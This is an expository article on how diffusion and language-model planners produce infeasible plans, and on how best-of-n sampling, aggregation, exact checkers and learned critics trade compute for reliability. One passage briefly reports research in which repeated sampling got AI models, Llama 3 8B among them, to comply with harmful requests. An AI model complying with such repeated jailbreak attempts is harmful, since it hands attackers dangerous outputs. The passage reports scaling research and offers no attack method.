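# Best-of-n sampling and plan aggregation as ways to avoid infeasible plans, and what they cost in compute

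## How generative planners come to produce infeasible plans

Best-of-n sampling and plan aggregation are two ways to get a reliable plan from a generative planner, a machine-learning model that writes plans by random sampling. Such a model learns from recorded behaviour, such as robot movements, routes through a maze or written instructions, and produces new plans that resemble the recordings. Two runs on the same problem give different plans, and occasionally one is impossible to carry out, for example because its path runs through a wall. Best-of-n sampling draws several plans for the same problem and uses the one with the highest score. Aggregation also draws several plans, but uses what they agree on. Neither method changes the model, but both take more computing time than drawing a single plan.

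A plan, or trajectory, is a sequence of future states, actions or both that a model produces before any of it is carried out. A plan is infeasible if it cannot be carried out as written because it breaks a physical law, a constraint or a precondition. A plan that takes a long detour is bad but still feasible.

### From noise to a trajectory

Much of the evidence comes from Diffuser, a planner that Janner, Du and colleagues introduced in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (2022). Diffuser is a diffusion model, the type behind many image generators. During training, a neural network learns to predict the random noise that has been added to recorded trajectories. To plan, Diffuser starts from random noise and uses the network to remove it step by step until a trajectory remains.

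A Diffuser plan is a table in which each column holds the state and action for one timestep. Planning starts with a table of random numbers. At each denoising step, a network estimates the noise in the table, and the program removes part of it and adds a little fresh randomness. The number of steps is fixed, at 20 in the simulated walking tasks and 100 in block stacking. After every step, the program overwrites the first state with the agent's current state so that the finished plan starts where the agent is. In a maze, it also overwrites the last state with the goal, and the network fills in the route between them. The program can also use guidance, in which a second network, trained to predict the reward of a partly noisy trajectory, pushes each step toward higher reward.

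Diffuser generates the whole trajectory at once, up to 384 timesteps in the largest maze. This avoids the accumulation of small errors in older learned models, which predicted each state from the one before. But within a single denoising step, its network combines only neighbouring timesteps, so a coherent full route depends on many rounds of local corrections. No step checks the result against a map or a simulator. The network learns about walls only indirectly, from recorded routes that never cross one.

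Janner and colleagues used open-loop planning in the mazes, drawing one plan and following it to the end, so the whole episode depended on that plan. In the walking tasks they used closed-loop planning, making a new plan after every step and executing only the first action of each. With closed-loop planning, a wall-crossing forty steps ahead may never matter, because the next plan replaces it. But an episode of several hundred steps needs several hundred draws, and any of them could produce a bad first move.

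Replanning helps a good deal but doesn't solve the problem. In *Refining Compositional Diffusion for Reliable Long-Horizon Planning*, Lee, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested CompDiffuser, a planner that joins short overlapping segments into one long plan. With an ant-like robot in a giant maze, periodic replanning raised the planner's success rate from 29% to 67%. Part of that gain came from correcting the robot when it drifted off a good route, rather than from fixing infeasible plans.

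### What can be wrong with a plan

The easiest defect to see is a path that crosses a wall. *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2023) shows routes generated by Diffuser that cut through maze walls or change direction abruptly, and a block-stacking sequence in which the robot arm destroys its tower while placing the last block.

A subtler defect is a transition that no action can produce. Many planners generate only states and leave the actions to an inverse dynamics model, a network that takes two successive states and returns the action leading from one to the other. Suppose a plan puts a robot's gripper at the left edge of a table and, a twentieth of a second later, at the right edge. Both positions are legal and no wall stands between them, but no motor command can move the gripper that far in that time. The inverse dynamics model returns a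 command anyway. *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2026) focuses mainly on this defect in a plan's opening transitions, because the agent acts on those immediately and then has to replan from a state that was not in the plan.

Plans written in words fail in similar ways. A language model's household plan may have the robot pour the milk before any step has opened the fridge, which leaves a precondition unmet. A travel plan with a $1,000 limit may include bookings that total $1,150. In both cases, each step is reasonable on its own, but the steps don't fit together.

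The most quoted illustration of how often planners produce infeasible plans comes from *Resisting Stochastic Risks in Diffusion Planners with the Trajectory Aggregation Tree* (Feng, Gu and colleagues, 2024), whose method merges sampled plans into a tree. They drew 64 Diffuser trajectories in a maze, and 5 of them (about 8%) crossed walls. This was one small batch in a figure meant to show the problem, and from sampling error alone the true rate for that maze problem could be anywhere from about 3% to 17%. Infeasible plans appear far more common in harder settings. In the giant ant maze, Lee, Luo and colleagues drew 20 CompDiffuser plans for each of five start-and-goal tasks, and the share that stayed clear of the walls ranged from 15% to 60% depending on the task.

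### Why a trained model still draws defective plans

Generative planners can produce infeasible plans because they sample at random from a distribution they have learned imperfectly, which leaves some probability in places where no real trajectory goes. Several of these papers refer to the "stochasticity" of diffusion models, but random sampling would be harmless if the model had learned the right distribution, since every draw from a distribution of feasible plans is feasible.

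In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) traced the leftover probability to gaps in the training data. They trained a diffusion model on numbers in three tight clusters, around 1, 2 and 3, and drew 100 million samples, some of which landed between the clusters. This happens because of how the network learns the score function, the direction in which it pushes a noisy sample (unrelated to scores for ranking plans). In the late denoising steps, the correct push reverses abruptly halfway between two clusters, so a sample at 1.49 should move down to 1 and one at 1.51 up to 2. A neural network learns a more gradual reversal, so a few samples near the midpoint get too weak a push and stay there. More training data and more denoising steps both made these samples rarer. Moving the third cluster from 3 to 4 also reduced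 the number in the widened gap.

These experiments used numbers and images, but the results carry over easily to plans. If half the recorded routes pass a pillar on the left and half on the right, the route in between goes through the pillar. Joining segments can cause a similar problem. Lee, Luo and colleagues show that neighbouring segments can end up on opposite sides of a gap, so averaging them where they overlap leaves the plan in the middle.

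Better training probably can't remove stray samples altogether without also losing useful new ones. A network that fitted its training target exactly would only reproduce the training examples. *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* (Chen, 2025) proves that, with just two training points at −1 and +1, a smoothed fit spreads samples over the whole interval between them. The same smoothing therefore produces both useful samples and stray ones. For example, a route halfway between two recorded routes is useful if it crosses open floor but causes a collision if it runs through a pillar. Chen's proofs cover very simple data, so this account is plausible but unproven for full-size planners. *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025) tries to sharpen the model's push toward the data only in the gaps between clusters.

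Lee and Choi (2025), in *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning*, attribute infeasible plans mainly to errors in guidance. If J is the reward of the finished plan, correct guidance at a noisy intermediate step follows the slope of log E[exp(J)], where E averages over all the clean plans that the noisy one could turn into. The usual training method instead produces a network that estimates E[J], which is never larger than log E[exp(J)] and generally has a different slope. Lee and Choi prove that for at least some noisy plans the error in the slope grows no slower than √d, where d is the number of values in the plan. Making a plan four times as long doubles this minimum error, and each guidance error can move the sample further from anything in the recordings.

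The argument is sound, but it cannot explain the best-known examples. Feng and colleagues ran Diffuser in their mazes with a fixed start and goal and no reward guidance, and it still produced routes through walls. Lee and Choi's own count of wall-crossings also comes from runs in which the planner received only a start and a goal. Guidance probably adds to the defects that imperfect learning already causes.

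### Terms for sampling and choosing

The sound-plan rate, p, is the probability that one sampled plan is feasible, and the defect rate is ε = 1 − p. For the 64 maze trajectories, the estimates are p ≈ 0.92 and ε ≈ 0.08. Both rates are specific to one input, meaning a particular start, goal and situation. The spread from 15% to 60% in the ant maze came from a single model in a single maze.

They also apply to whole plans, whereas Feng and colleagues use ε for the chance that a single state in a plan is defective. If states failed independently, a 0.1% defect chance per state would give a plan of 384 states about a 32% chance of containing at least one defect. Neighbouring states do not fail independently, so the real figure would differ, but a low error rate per state does not guarantee a low one for the whole plan.

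A candidate is one of the n plans sampled for the same input. A checker is a program that determines without error whether a candidate is feasible, for example by using an exact map of the maze or adding up the travel bookings. A scorer is a learned or approximate function that gives each candidate a number and can be wrong. Best-of-n sampling scores all n candidates and uses the one with the highest score. If five of 64 candidates cut through a wall, a scorer that rewards short routes could easily rank one of those five highest. Aggregation doesn't need a scorer because it chooses what to do based on agreement among the candidates, by voting, merging or averaging.

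Two further quantities measure generation and selection separately. Coverage is the probability that at least one of the n candidates is sound. The selection gap is coverage minus the rate at which the chosen plan is sound. A perfect checker reduces this gap to zero, but an inaccurate scorer can leave most of it in place.

Sampling many candidates and keeping the best is much older than diffusion models. In control engineering, random shooting draws action sequences at random, uses a model to predict where each would lead, and executes the best. The cross-entropy method repeats this sampling several times, each time focusing on the region around the best sequences so far. Janner and colleagues note that planners with learned models often relied on these crude methods because stronger optimisers exploited the models' errors. In language processing, parsers and translation systems of the early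 2000s commonly produced a list of candidate outputs, which a second model then reranked.

### Repairing the generator instead

Sampling many plans is one of several ways to avoid infeasible ones. Another is to intervene during denoising so that each sampled plan is less likely to be defective.

Lee, Kim and Choi's restoration gap measures how much a finished plan changes when noise is added and the diffusion model denoises it again, averaged over several noise levels. A feasible plan tends to come back nearly unchanged. A route through a wall resembles nothing in the recordings used for training, so the model tends to change it more, and the gap is large. They train a network to predict this gap and use it to guide each denoising step toward plans with a small gap. On the large maze, the average score rose from 123.5 to 135.4, on a scale where 100 stands for a reference expert. On the medium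 mazes it barely changed. They also prove that a threshold on the gap can detect infeasible plans with few errors, but the proof assumes that the model's denoising push is clearly stronger on infeasible plans than on feasible ones, which is most of what needs to be shown. The gap predictor also makes mistakes, and they had to add a penalty to keep the guidance from favoring plans that it wrongly scores as good.

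LoMAP, the method of Lee and Choi, trains no new network. After each guided denoising step it

1. estimates the clean plan that the current noisy one is heading for,
2. finds the recorded trajectories most similar to that estimate,
3. adds the matching amount of noise to those neighbours,
4. computes the few directions that account for 99% of the variation among them, and
5. projects the current plan onto those directions, discarding the rest.

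LoMAP is based on the idea that feasible plans occupy a thin surface, or manifold, inside the space of all possible tables of numbers, and that the neighbours can be used to estimate the surface's local shape. It raised Diffuser's score on the large maze from 123.0 to 151.9. It also reduced wall-crossings, but the size of the reduction is unclear because the paper defines the measure in two ways. In the text, a start-and-goal pair fails if any of its sampled plans crosses a wall, while in the plot's caption the measure is the fraction of plans that do. With 64 plans per pair and 8% of plans crossing a wall, the first measure would give over 99% and the second 8%. The geometry also suggests that the method can fail when some neighbours pass a pillar on one side and some on the other, because blends of them pass through the pillar and the projection doesn't remove those blends.

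Both repairs need access to the inside of the denoising loop, and each needs either an extra trained network or the recordings themselves at planning time. Drawing more candidates needs only the ability to run the model again, and it is not obviously weaker. Lu, Han and colleagues (2025) trained and evaluated over 6,000 diffusion models for *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* and found that unguided sampling followed by selection with a learned critic can beat guided sampling. The approaches can also be combined, since a repair lowers ε for each draw and several candidates can then be drawn at that lower ε. When Feng and colleagues added their aggregation tree to a planner that already had restoration-gap guidance, its average score over nine walking tasks rose from 81.2 to 84.0.

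## How the chance of having at least one feasible plan grows with the number of samples

For a single input, coverage follows directly from the sound-plan rate p. A generative planner starts each candidate from fresh random noise, so for a given start, goal and situation the candidates succeed or fail independently. One candidate is defective with probability 1 − p, and all n are defective with probability (1 − p)^n. Coverage, the chance that at least one is sound, is therefore

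1 − (1 − p)^n.

If one plan in twenty is feasible (p = 0.05), 16 candidates have a 56% chance of including at least one feasible plan, and 64 have a 96% chance. Each extra candidate multiplies the chance that none is feasible by 0.95, so that chance falls exponentially. Reducing it to 1% takes about 90 candidates.

Average coverage grows much more slowly than this formula suggests, because a planner is used on many different inputs and p varies among them. The formula would hold for the average if p were the same for every input. In the previous section's maze, where 8% of Diffuser's plans crossed a wall, two candidates would then both be defective only 0.6% of the time. On the hardest ant-maze task, where 15% of plans stayed clear of the walls, 29 candidates would bring coverage to 99%.

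### Why average coverage flattens

Suppose that in 90% of the states a robot encounters, half of its plans are feasible (p = 0.5), and in the other 10%, only one plan in a thousand is feasible (p = 0.001). The average p is 0.45. The table compares the true average coverage with the coverage the formula gives for that average p.

| Candidates per state | True average coverage | Formula with the average p |
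|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| 16 | 90.2% | 99.99% |
| 64 | 90.6% | over 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 96.3% | over 99.99% |

With 16 candidates per state, nearly all the easy states have at least one feasible plan, but hardly any of the hard ones do. Going from 16 to 64 therefore raises the share of states with a feasible plan by less than half a percentage point, and reaching 99% takes about 2,300 candidates per state. Someone who stopped at 64 might well conclude that no feasible plan exists for the remaining 9% of states.

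Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that, with two or more candidates, using the average p overestimates average coverage unless p is the same for every input. This is because (1 − p)^n is a convex function of p. If two inputs start with the same p, lowering it on one adds more failures than raising it by the same amount on the other removes. Average coverage also can't exceed the share of inputs with p above 0, since no number of candidates will cover the rest.

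### The power law

How slowly the last failures disappear depends on how many inputs have p close to zero. After n draws, inputs with p well above 1/n almost all have a sound candidate, while those with p well below 1/n mostly still have none. If all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally common, the average failure rate is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1),

so it takes 99 candidates to bring failure down to 1%. If p were 0.5 for every input, seven would be enough.

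More generally, if the density of inputs near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), the average failure rate eventually falls as the power law n^(−b). A smaller b means more inputs have p near zero. Halving the failure rate takes 2^(1/b) times as many candidates, which is 2 times as many when b = 1 and 16 times when b = 1/4.

The first large measurements came from language models. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 answers per problem on sets of maths and programming problems. They also gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct up to 250 attempts at each of a set of real software issues. It solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with at least one of 250. Most of their coverage curves fitted c ≈ exp(a·n^b), where c is the average share of problems solved by at least one of n attempts, and a and b are negative constants. The fit was noticeably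 worse for one model on formal proofs. The Pythia models, a family of small language models, solved none of the competitive programming problems even with 10,000 attempts per problem.

These curves were puzzling because failure on any one problem should fall exponentially with the number of samples. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalysed Pythia's attempts at 128 maths problems and repeated attempts to make several AI models comply with 159 harmful requests. They found that the failure rate fell exponentially on each problem or request, while the average across them usually followed a power law. They also proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of p, the chance that a single sample succeeds, behaves like p^(b−1) near zero. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds.

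Llama 3 8B was an exception that supports this explanation. Attackers got it to comply with every harmful request within the allowed number of attempts, so there were no near-impossible requests to slow the average improvement, which was faster than any power law.

p varies widely across the problems behind such curves. Bay and Yearick measured this variation in Brown and colleagues' records by dividing the variance of p by m(1 − m), where m is the average p. The resulting index is 0 if p is the same for every problem, and 1 if the model always solves some problems and never solves the others. It ranged from 0.41 to 0.61 for two Llama models on two sets of maths problems. It is only 0.09 in the example with two kinds of state, so that example does not exaggerate how much inputs differ.

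Large tests take a lot of compute, so several researchers have tried to forecast coverage from small ones. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a distribution to the measured success rates and derive b from it. On synthetic data, this took 100 to 10,000 times less compute than fitting the coverage curve directly. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a fitted distribution to forecast coverage itself at large n.

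All such forecasts depend on an assumption about the hardest inputs. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that sampling n plans per input determines only the first n moments of the distribution of p (the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^n). Coverage with more than n plans also depends on higher moments, which the forecaster has to get from the assumed shape of the distribution. For example, an input with p = 0.001 has a 98% chance of yielding no sound plan in 20 samples. It then looks the same as an input with p = 0, although 5,000 samples would almost certainly include a sound plan.

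### Measurements on robots

Coverage flattens for robot trajectories too. Cao, Moorthy and colleagues (2025), in *C-Free-Uniform*, measured how often at least one sampled path reached a nearby goal without a collision. They ran 3,000 trials for each number of samples, on 300 maps of cluttered surroundings, with goals that a collision-free path could always reach. They compared several ways of generating the paths:

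| Sampled paths | Noise around one path | Spread over all reachable positions | Spread over free space on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 4.9% | 17.8% | 43.8% |
| 512 | 6.4% | 31.4% | 56.4% |
| 4,096 | 9.0% | 50.8% | 74.8% |

Going from 128 to 4,096 noisy paths raised coverage from 4.9% to only 9.0%. If p had been the same in every trial, coverage would have reached about 80%. Even for the best sampler, a network that takes the map as input, 32 times as many paths cut the failure rate only from 56% to 25%.

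The gains were smaller still when Cao and colleagues used these samplers in controllers that steered a simulated robot along whole routes and replanned as it moved. With the map-based sampler, the same 32-fold increase in samples raised the success rate from 48.3% to 57.4%. The controllers used only a map of the robot's immediate surroundings, so the robot could still get stuck in a U-shaped dead end however many paths it sampled.

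Some papers on diffusion planners for robot arms report coverage as "success rate". *Motion Planning Diffusion* (Carvalho, Le and colleagues, 2024) counts a problem as solved if at least one trajectory in the batch is free of collisions, and reports the share of collision-free trajectories separately. *Keypoint-based Diffusion for Robotic Motion Planning on the NICOL Robot* (2025) uses a similar criterion and shows both successful plans and plans that fail to avoid the obstacle from the same batch. Such figures are reasonable if an exact collision check will pick the plan, but they overstate how often a single sample would work.

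The largest robot experiment measured error rather than coverage. Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025), in *RoboMonkey*, studied vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output the robot's next movement. They picked 1,000 moments at random from recordings of a real robot arm, each with its instruction and the movement recorded in the demonstration. For each moment they generated 10,000 candidate movements, calculated how far each one was from the recorded movement, and kept the closest. They generated the candidates in three ways:

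- sampling repeatedly from the model,
- taking four samples from the model, fitting a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to them and drawing all the candidates from that, and
- choosing movements completely at random.

All three methods kept improving as the number of candidates grew. Sampling from the model gave the smallest error, and the Gaussian method came close with much less computing. For the Gaussian method they fitted the curve

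log e ≈ log a + b log k,

where e is the error of the closest of k candidates, and a and b are constants. This is a power law, e ≈ a·k^b, with b negative. For OpenVLA, a widely used open model, 10,000 samples reduced the error by 59.3%. If one such line holds over the whole range, b is about −0.1, and each tenfold increase in samples removes only about a fifth of the remaining error.

These results are weaker evidence for sampling than they look. The best of just over 100 completely random movements was closer to the recorded movement than OpenVLA's usual single output, because with enough points scattered over a space, one of them will be close to any target. Finding the closest candidate also requires knowing the recorded movement, which a robot doing a new task doesn't have. Distance from the recorded movement is also an unreliable measure of whether a movement would work. A gripper might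 pick up a cup equally well from the opposite side, while a movement only a centimetre off could knock it over.

### Near-duplicates and how to avoid them

Extra candidates add little when they are all nearly the same plan. The coverage formula still holds, because the draws are independent for a given input, but they come from a distribution concentrated on one route. p is then close to 1 if that route is open and close to 0 if it is blocked. A lack of diversity is therefore one reason p varies between inputs.

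Early evidence came from programming. In *Planning in Natural Language Improves LLM Search for Code Generation*, first released in 2024, Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write five solution ideas for each of 75 problems and then 25 programs for each idea. Programs based on the same idea tended to nearly all pass or nearly all fail, so success depended mainly on the idea, and rewriting the code for a bad idea rarely helped.

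PlanSearch varies the ideas before writing any code. It prompts the model for observations about the problem, combines them in different ways into written plans, and turns each plan into a program. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, coverage with 200 programs rose from 55.6% under ordinary repeated sampling to 77.0%. Across the models and methods tested, sets of programs with more varied ideas gained more from extra samples.

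More varied sampling can lower the success rate of a single draw, as PlanSearch often did for single programs. Suppose p is 0.9 for half of all inputs and 0.001 for the rest, and a more varied sampler changes it to 0.4 for all of them. Success with one draw falls from 45% to 40%, but coverage with four draws rises from 50% to 87%.

Rewording a robot's instruction can produce more varied candidates without retraining the model. Vision-language-action models are sensitive to wording, so "put the carrot on the plate" and "place the carrot onto the dish" can lead to different movements. In *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning*, Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the test from *RoboMonkey* to 1,000 recorded moments, using a second model to reword the instructions. Generating one movement for each of many rewordings gave a smaller best-candidate error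 than repeated sampling or Gaussian noise, and generating several movements for each rewording reduced the error further.

This comparison has the same weakness as the original test because it picks the best candidate using the recorded movement. Rewording an instruction can also change its meaning, so some of the added variety may be movements for the wrong task.

*PlanDiv* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) builds the variety into the model. A small network produces up to eight latent plans from the camera images and the instruction. A latent plan is a list of numbers that steers the rest of the model toward one way of doing the task. A decoder then generates a short sequence of movements for each latent plan. The model learns these plans without labels. Each training demonstration mainly updates the latent plans that already fit it best, and a penalty keeps the plans from becoming too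 similar.

The decoder can also generate several candidates under one latent plan, which allows a direct comparison within the same trained model. Zhang and colleagues ran this comparison from a set of starting states in CALVIN, a simulated benchmark of tabletop tasks. They executed each candidate for eight steps, let a fixed reference policy continue from there, and recorded whether the robot completed the task, which is a stricter standard than feasibility. The last column of the table shows the coverage formula's result if every state had the same p.

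| Candidates | One latent plan | Different latent plans | Formula with p = 0.762 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.2% | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| 2 | 80.2% | 83.4% | 94.3% |
| 4 | 83.2% | 88.8% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 86.1% | 92.1% | over 99.9% |

Four different plans covered more states than eight candidates under the same plan. Candidates under the same plan differed in 18% of their tokens, the units that encode the movements, compared with 30% for candidates under different plans. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues changed only the latent plan and kept the random numbers fixed. In 16.2% of states, this changed whether the robot succeeded, compared with 7.2% when they changed only the random numbers.

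The advantage also held in longer runs, in which the robot had to complete five tasks in a row. Success rose from 56.9% with one candidate to 64.4% with eight candidates under one plan and 69.9% with eight under different plans. Variety alone did not explain the gain. In a variant that trained every latent plan equally on every demonstration, the robot used its plans more evenly than in the full system, but extra candidates helped it less.

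Zhang and colleagues also tested a real robot arm on two tasks that each had two solutions, such as passing an obstacle on either side. PlanDiv succeeded in 51 of 54 trials, while a standard model that outputs a single sequence of movements succeeded in 40. On a task with only one solution, PlanDiv succeeded in 25 of 25 trials and the standard model in 24. This fits their explanation, but the standard model had almost no room to improve on the easier task. The two systems also differ in how they generate movements, not just in how many plans they produce. Drawing candidates from several different models can also add variety, as long as the models do not share the same errors.

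### Coverage as a ceiling

Coverage is an upper limit on how often the chosen plan can be sound, because no selection method can find a sound plan in a set that doesn't contain one. Without a perfect checker, selection usually falls short of this limit. For example, Zhang and colleagues measured 88.8% coverage with four different latent plans, but choosing the candidate the model rated most probable succeeded in 83.2% of states, a selection gap of 5.6 percentage points.

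Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the samples, can be far higher than the accuracy of the answers finally chosen. When Brown and colleagues increased the number of answers per maths problem from 100 to 10,000, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. When they chose the final answer by majority vote or with learned scorers, the largest improvement in accuracy was from 40.50% to 41.41%. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) shows that the failure rate on a single problem falls exponentially with the number of samples, n, only if selection is perfect. With an imperfect scorer, it may fall only as a power of n, and in some cases extra candidates make the chosen answer worse.

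## Choosing a plan with a feasibility check or a learned score

Drawing many plans doesn't help without a way to choose among them. In *RAPiD*, Reddy, Barua and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the benefit comes from that choice. RAPiD is a planner for self-driving cars, trained to imitate a slower diffusion planner in only two denoising steps. A critic, a network that predicts future reward, then picks one of 32 candidates. They also tried the design on AntMaze, a set of simulated mazes that an ant-like robot has to cross, where each candidate was a single action rather than a whole plan. The table gives scores out of 100.

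| Maze | One sample | Random pick from 32 | Critic's pick from 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, "play" data | 4.6 | 7.8 | 73.4 |
| Medium, "diverse" data | 7.8 | 6.5 | 81.9 |
| Large, "play" data | 1.8 | 1.0 | 57.8 |
| Large, "diverse" data | 1.3 | 1.8 | 48.9 |

A random pick from 32 independent draws has the same distribution as a single draw, so the first two columns can differ only by noise, and the entire improvement comes from the critic.

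The improvement is so large partly because the robot chooses again at every step and small error rates compound. Suppose a run succeeds only if 100 choices in a row are good. If 97.5% of single samples are good, the robot succeeds 8% of the time. If the critic raises that to 99.9%, the robot succeeds 90% of the time.

The effect was much smaller in driving, where each candidate was a whole eight-second trajectory. On nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded traffic, one sample scored 79.20, a random pick from 32 scored 79.15 and the critic's pick scored 82.13. The slower planner that RAPiD imitates scored 82.80 without the critic. Using the critic therefore roughly made up for the quality lost in speeding up the planner.

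A critic also can't help when none of the samples is good. When Reddy and colleagues cut the AntMaze sampler from two denoising steps to one, using the critic to choose from 32 samples scored 0.0 in all four mazes. They attribute this to the single step, which averages valid options into an action that matches none of them.

### When an exact check exists

With a checker, the program discards every infeasible candidate and uses one that remains. The success rate then equals coverage. If p = 0.15, a random pick succeeds 15% of the time however many plans the model draws, while checking 16 candidates succeeds 93% of the time. The program can also test each plan as it arrives and stop at the first one that passes, which takes 1/p draws on average, or about seven at p = 0.15.

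For a plan written in words, the checker can be a plan validator, a program that simulates the plan on a list of facts. Every action has preconditions, which must be true before it, and effects, which change the facts. In Blocksworld, a standard test problem in which a robot hand restacks blocks, the hand can pick up block A only if the hand is empty and nothing is on top of A. The validator takes the steps in order, checks each one's preconditions against the current facts and applies its effects. At the end it checks whether the goal is among the facts.

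Suppose B starts on top of A and the goal is A on top of B. The plan "pick up A, stack A on B" fails at the first step because B is in the way. The plan "unstack B from A, put B down, pick up A, stack A on B" passes the check. Checking a plan takes one pass through its steps, which is usually far less work than finding one.

A checker is exact only about the rules and facts it contains. A program that adds up the cost of travel bookings will pass a plan to visit a museum on the day it closes, unless someone has entered the opening hours. A checker that relies on a robot's map may pass a route blocked by a chair that someone moved this morning. Feasible plans can also differ greatly in quality, so choosing among them often requires a second rule, such as taking the shortest.

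In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) had small language models write procedures for detecting heartbeats in electrocardiogram recordings. Each procedure specified settings such as filters, a sampling rate and a detection threshold, and had to stay within limits on delay, processor cycles and memory. A program can compute whether a procedure meets these limits, but they selected procedures with a learned filter. The filter separated feasible from infeasible procedures almost perfectly, so it worked nearly as well as the program would have.

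With 16 candidates per request, the chosen procedure still broke a limit in about 15% of cases. In nearly all of these cases, none of the candidates was feasible, so a better filter would not have helped. A rule that only ranks candidates returns one even when all are infeasible. An exact checker would have rejected all 16, and the system could then have drawn more candidates or stopped.

A procedure that passed the feasibility filter could still find the heartbeats inaccurately. The chosen procedure met both the feasibility and accuracy requirements for only 49.5% of requests with one language model and 56.5% with another.

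### Ranking plans with a learned critic

Many planners have no exact checker, or need to choose among plans that would all pass one. The usual substitute is a critic. Diffusion Veteran is a planner that Lu and colleagues assembled from the best design choices in their large comparison of diffusion models. At each decision, it works as follows:

1. A diffusion model draws 50 plans from the current state, without guidance. Each plan is a list of future states and contains no actions.
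2. A critic predicts the total future reward of each finished plan, counting distant rewards slightly less than near ones.
3. The program keeps the plan with the highest prediction.
4. An inverse dynamics model supplies the action that leads to the next state in that plan.
5. The robot executes the action, and the process starts again.

All three networks learn from the same recordings. The critic learns to predict the reward that followed each recorded sequence of states. It scores only finished plans, so it doesn't have to learn the value of partly denoised ones. Its training took 200,000 updates, compared with a million for the critics that score noisy plans during guidance.

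Lu and colleagues compared this method with classifier guidance, which Diffuser uses, and classifier-free guidance. In classifier-free guidance, the diffusion model receives the desired reward as an extra input, and the user asks for a high one. The table shows average scores. The first three rows use the spacing between planned states that worked best for each method.

| Tasks | Critic's pick from 50 | Classifier guidance | Classifier-free guidance | One unguided plan |
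|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D (a point in a maze) | 163.6 | 127.3 | 93.5 | 58.8 |
| AntMaze | 83.2 | 71.3 | 57.1 | 68.3 |
| Kitchen (a robot arm) | 83.8 | 62.3 | 88.6 | 64.5 |
| Adroit (a robot hand) | 69.5 | 62.0 | 67.7 | 60.9 |

Selection scored highest on every task except the kitchen, where classifier-free guidance scored about five points higher. Selection also needed less tuning. Lu and colleagues had to tune the guidance strength for the guided methods on each task, and for classifier-free guidance they also had to tune the target reward.

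The AntMaze result depends heavily on the spacing between planned states. With states 25 steps apart, the plan the critic rated highest scored 83.2, compared with 68.3 for a single unguided plan. With states five steps apart, the highest-rated plan did worse than a single unguided plan, scoring 29.6 against 41.4.

To explain the kitchen result, Lu and colleagues looked at the recordings. Many of the maze recordings were optimal or nearly so, while most of the kitchen recordings were mediocre. They proposed that selection beats guidance when a substantial part of the training data is expert behaviour. This makes sense because selection can only return a plan that the model would have drawn anyway. The chance of getting at least one excellent plan in 50 unguided draws is 92% if 5% of the model's plans are excellent, but only 5% if 0.1% are. Guidance changes the distribution of plans, so it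 can make excellent ones more common.

The Adroit results allow a rough test of this idea, because four of the eight datasets came from an expert and the other four were half imitation data. On the expert data, selection averaged 115.4 and classifier-free guidance 111.7. On the mixed data, both averaged about 24. That pattern fits the hypothesis, but without one task, hammering a nail, classifier-free guidance would be slightly ahead on the expert data. The hypothesis also doesn't explain why classifier guidance scored slightly below a single unguided plan on the kitchen tasks.

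### Why feasibility needs its own score

The critic in Diffusion Veteran is trained only on trajectories that really happened, so it never learns to give a low score to a route through a wall. The problem is worse in the mazes because the reward subtracts a point for every step before the goal. Suppose the candidates are two sound routes of 60 and 75 steps and a 40-step route that cuts through a wall. A critic that has learned perfectly that shorter is better, and is accurate on every training trajectory, will rank the impossible route first.

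A critic can learn both jobs if its training data includes failures. Reddy and colleagues trained theirs on recorded human driving and on trajectories from the diffusion planner, and a program scored each trajectory for collisions, comfort, progress and other qualities. This approach requires a simulator or rules to score the failures, and the critic's choices reflect how the program weighs those qualities. Reddy and colleagues gave comfort more weight than the standard benchmark does and progress less. On one set of reactive traffic scenes, RAPiD scored 0.955 for collision avoidance, compared with 0.947 for the original diffusion planner, but it scored 0.885 for progress, compared with the original's 0.937.

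SAGE requires neither a simulator nor examples of failure. Yuan Lu and colleagues took the planner from Haofei Lu's Diffusion Veteran study, left its generator and critic unchanged, and added a second score for feasibility, which measures whether the opening steps of a plan follow from one another.

It uses two networks, both trained only on recordings. The first, an encoder, turns a state into a list of 256 numbers called a latent. It learns by predicting the latents of states up to five steps ahead from a sequence of 16 recorded states with parts hidden. This encourages it to keep the information that matters for how the situation will develop. The second network takes a latent and an action and predicts the next latent. Early in training, its predictions tended not to depend on the action, because the next state is often easy to guess from the current one. Yuan Lu's team therefore added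 a penalty that applies when the prediction stays accurate even with an action from a different recording.

For each candidate plan, the program computes an energy, the average prediction error over the first K transitions:

E = (1/K) Σ ‖f(z_k, a_k) − z_{k+1}‖, for k = 0 to K − 1.

Here z_k is the latent of the plan's k-th state, a_k is the action the inverse dynamics model gives for that transition, f is the prediction network, and ‖·‖ is the sum of the absolute differences. The first section's example of a gripper that jumps across a table shows why this works. Given the inverse dynamics model's command for the jump, the prediction network predicts only a small movement, but the plan puts the gripper at the far edge, so the error is large.

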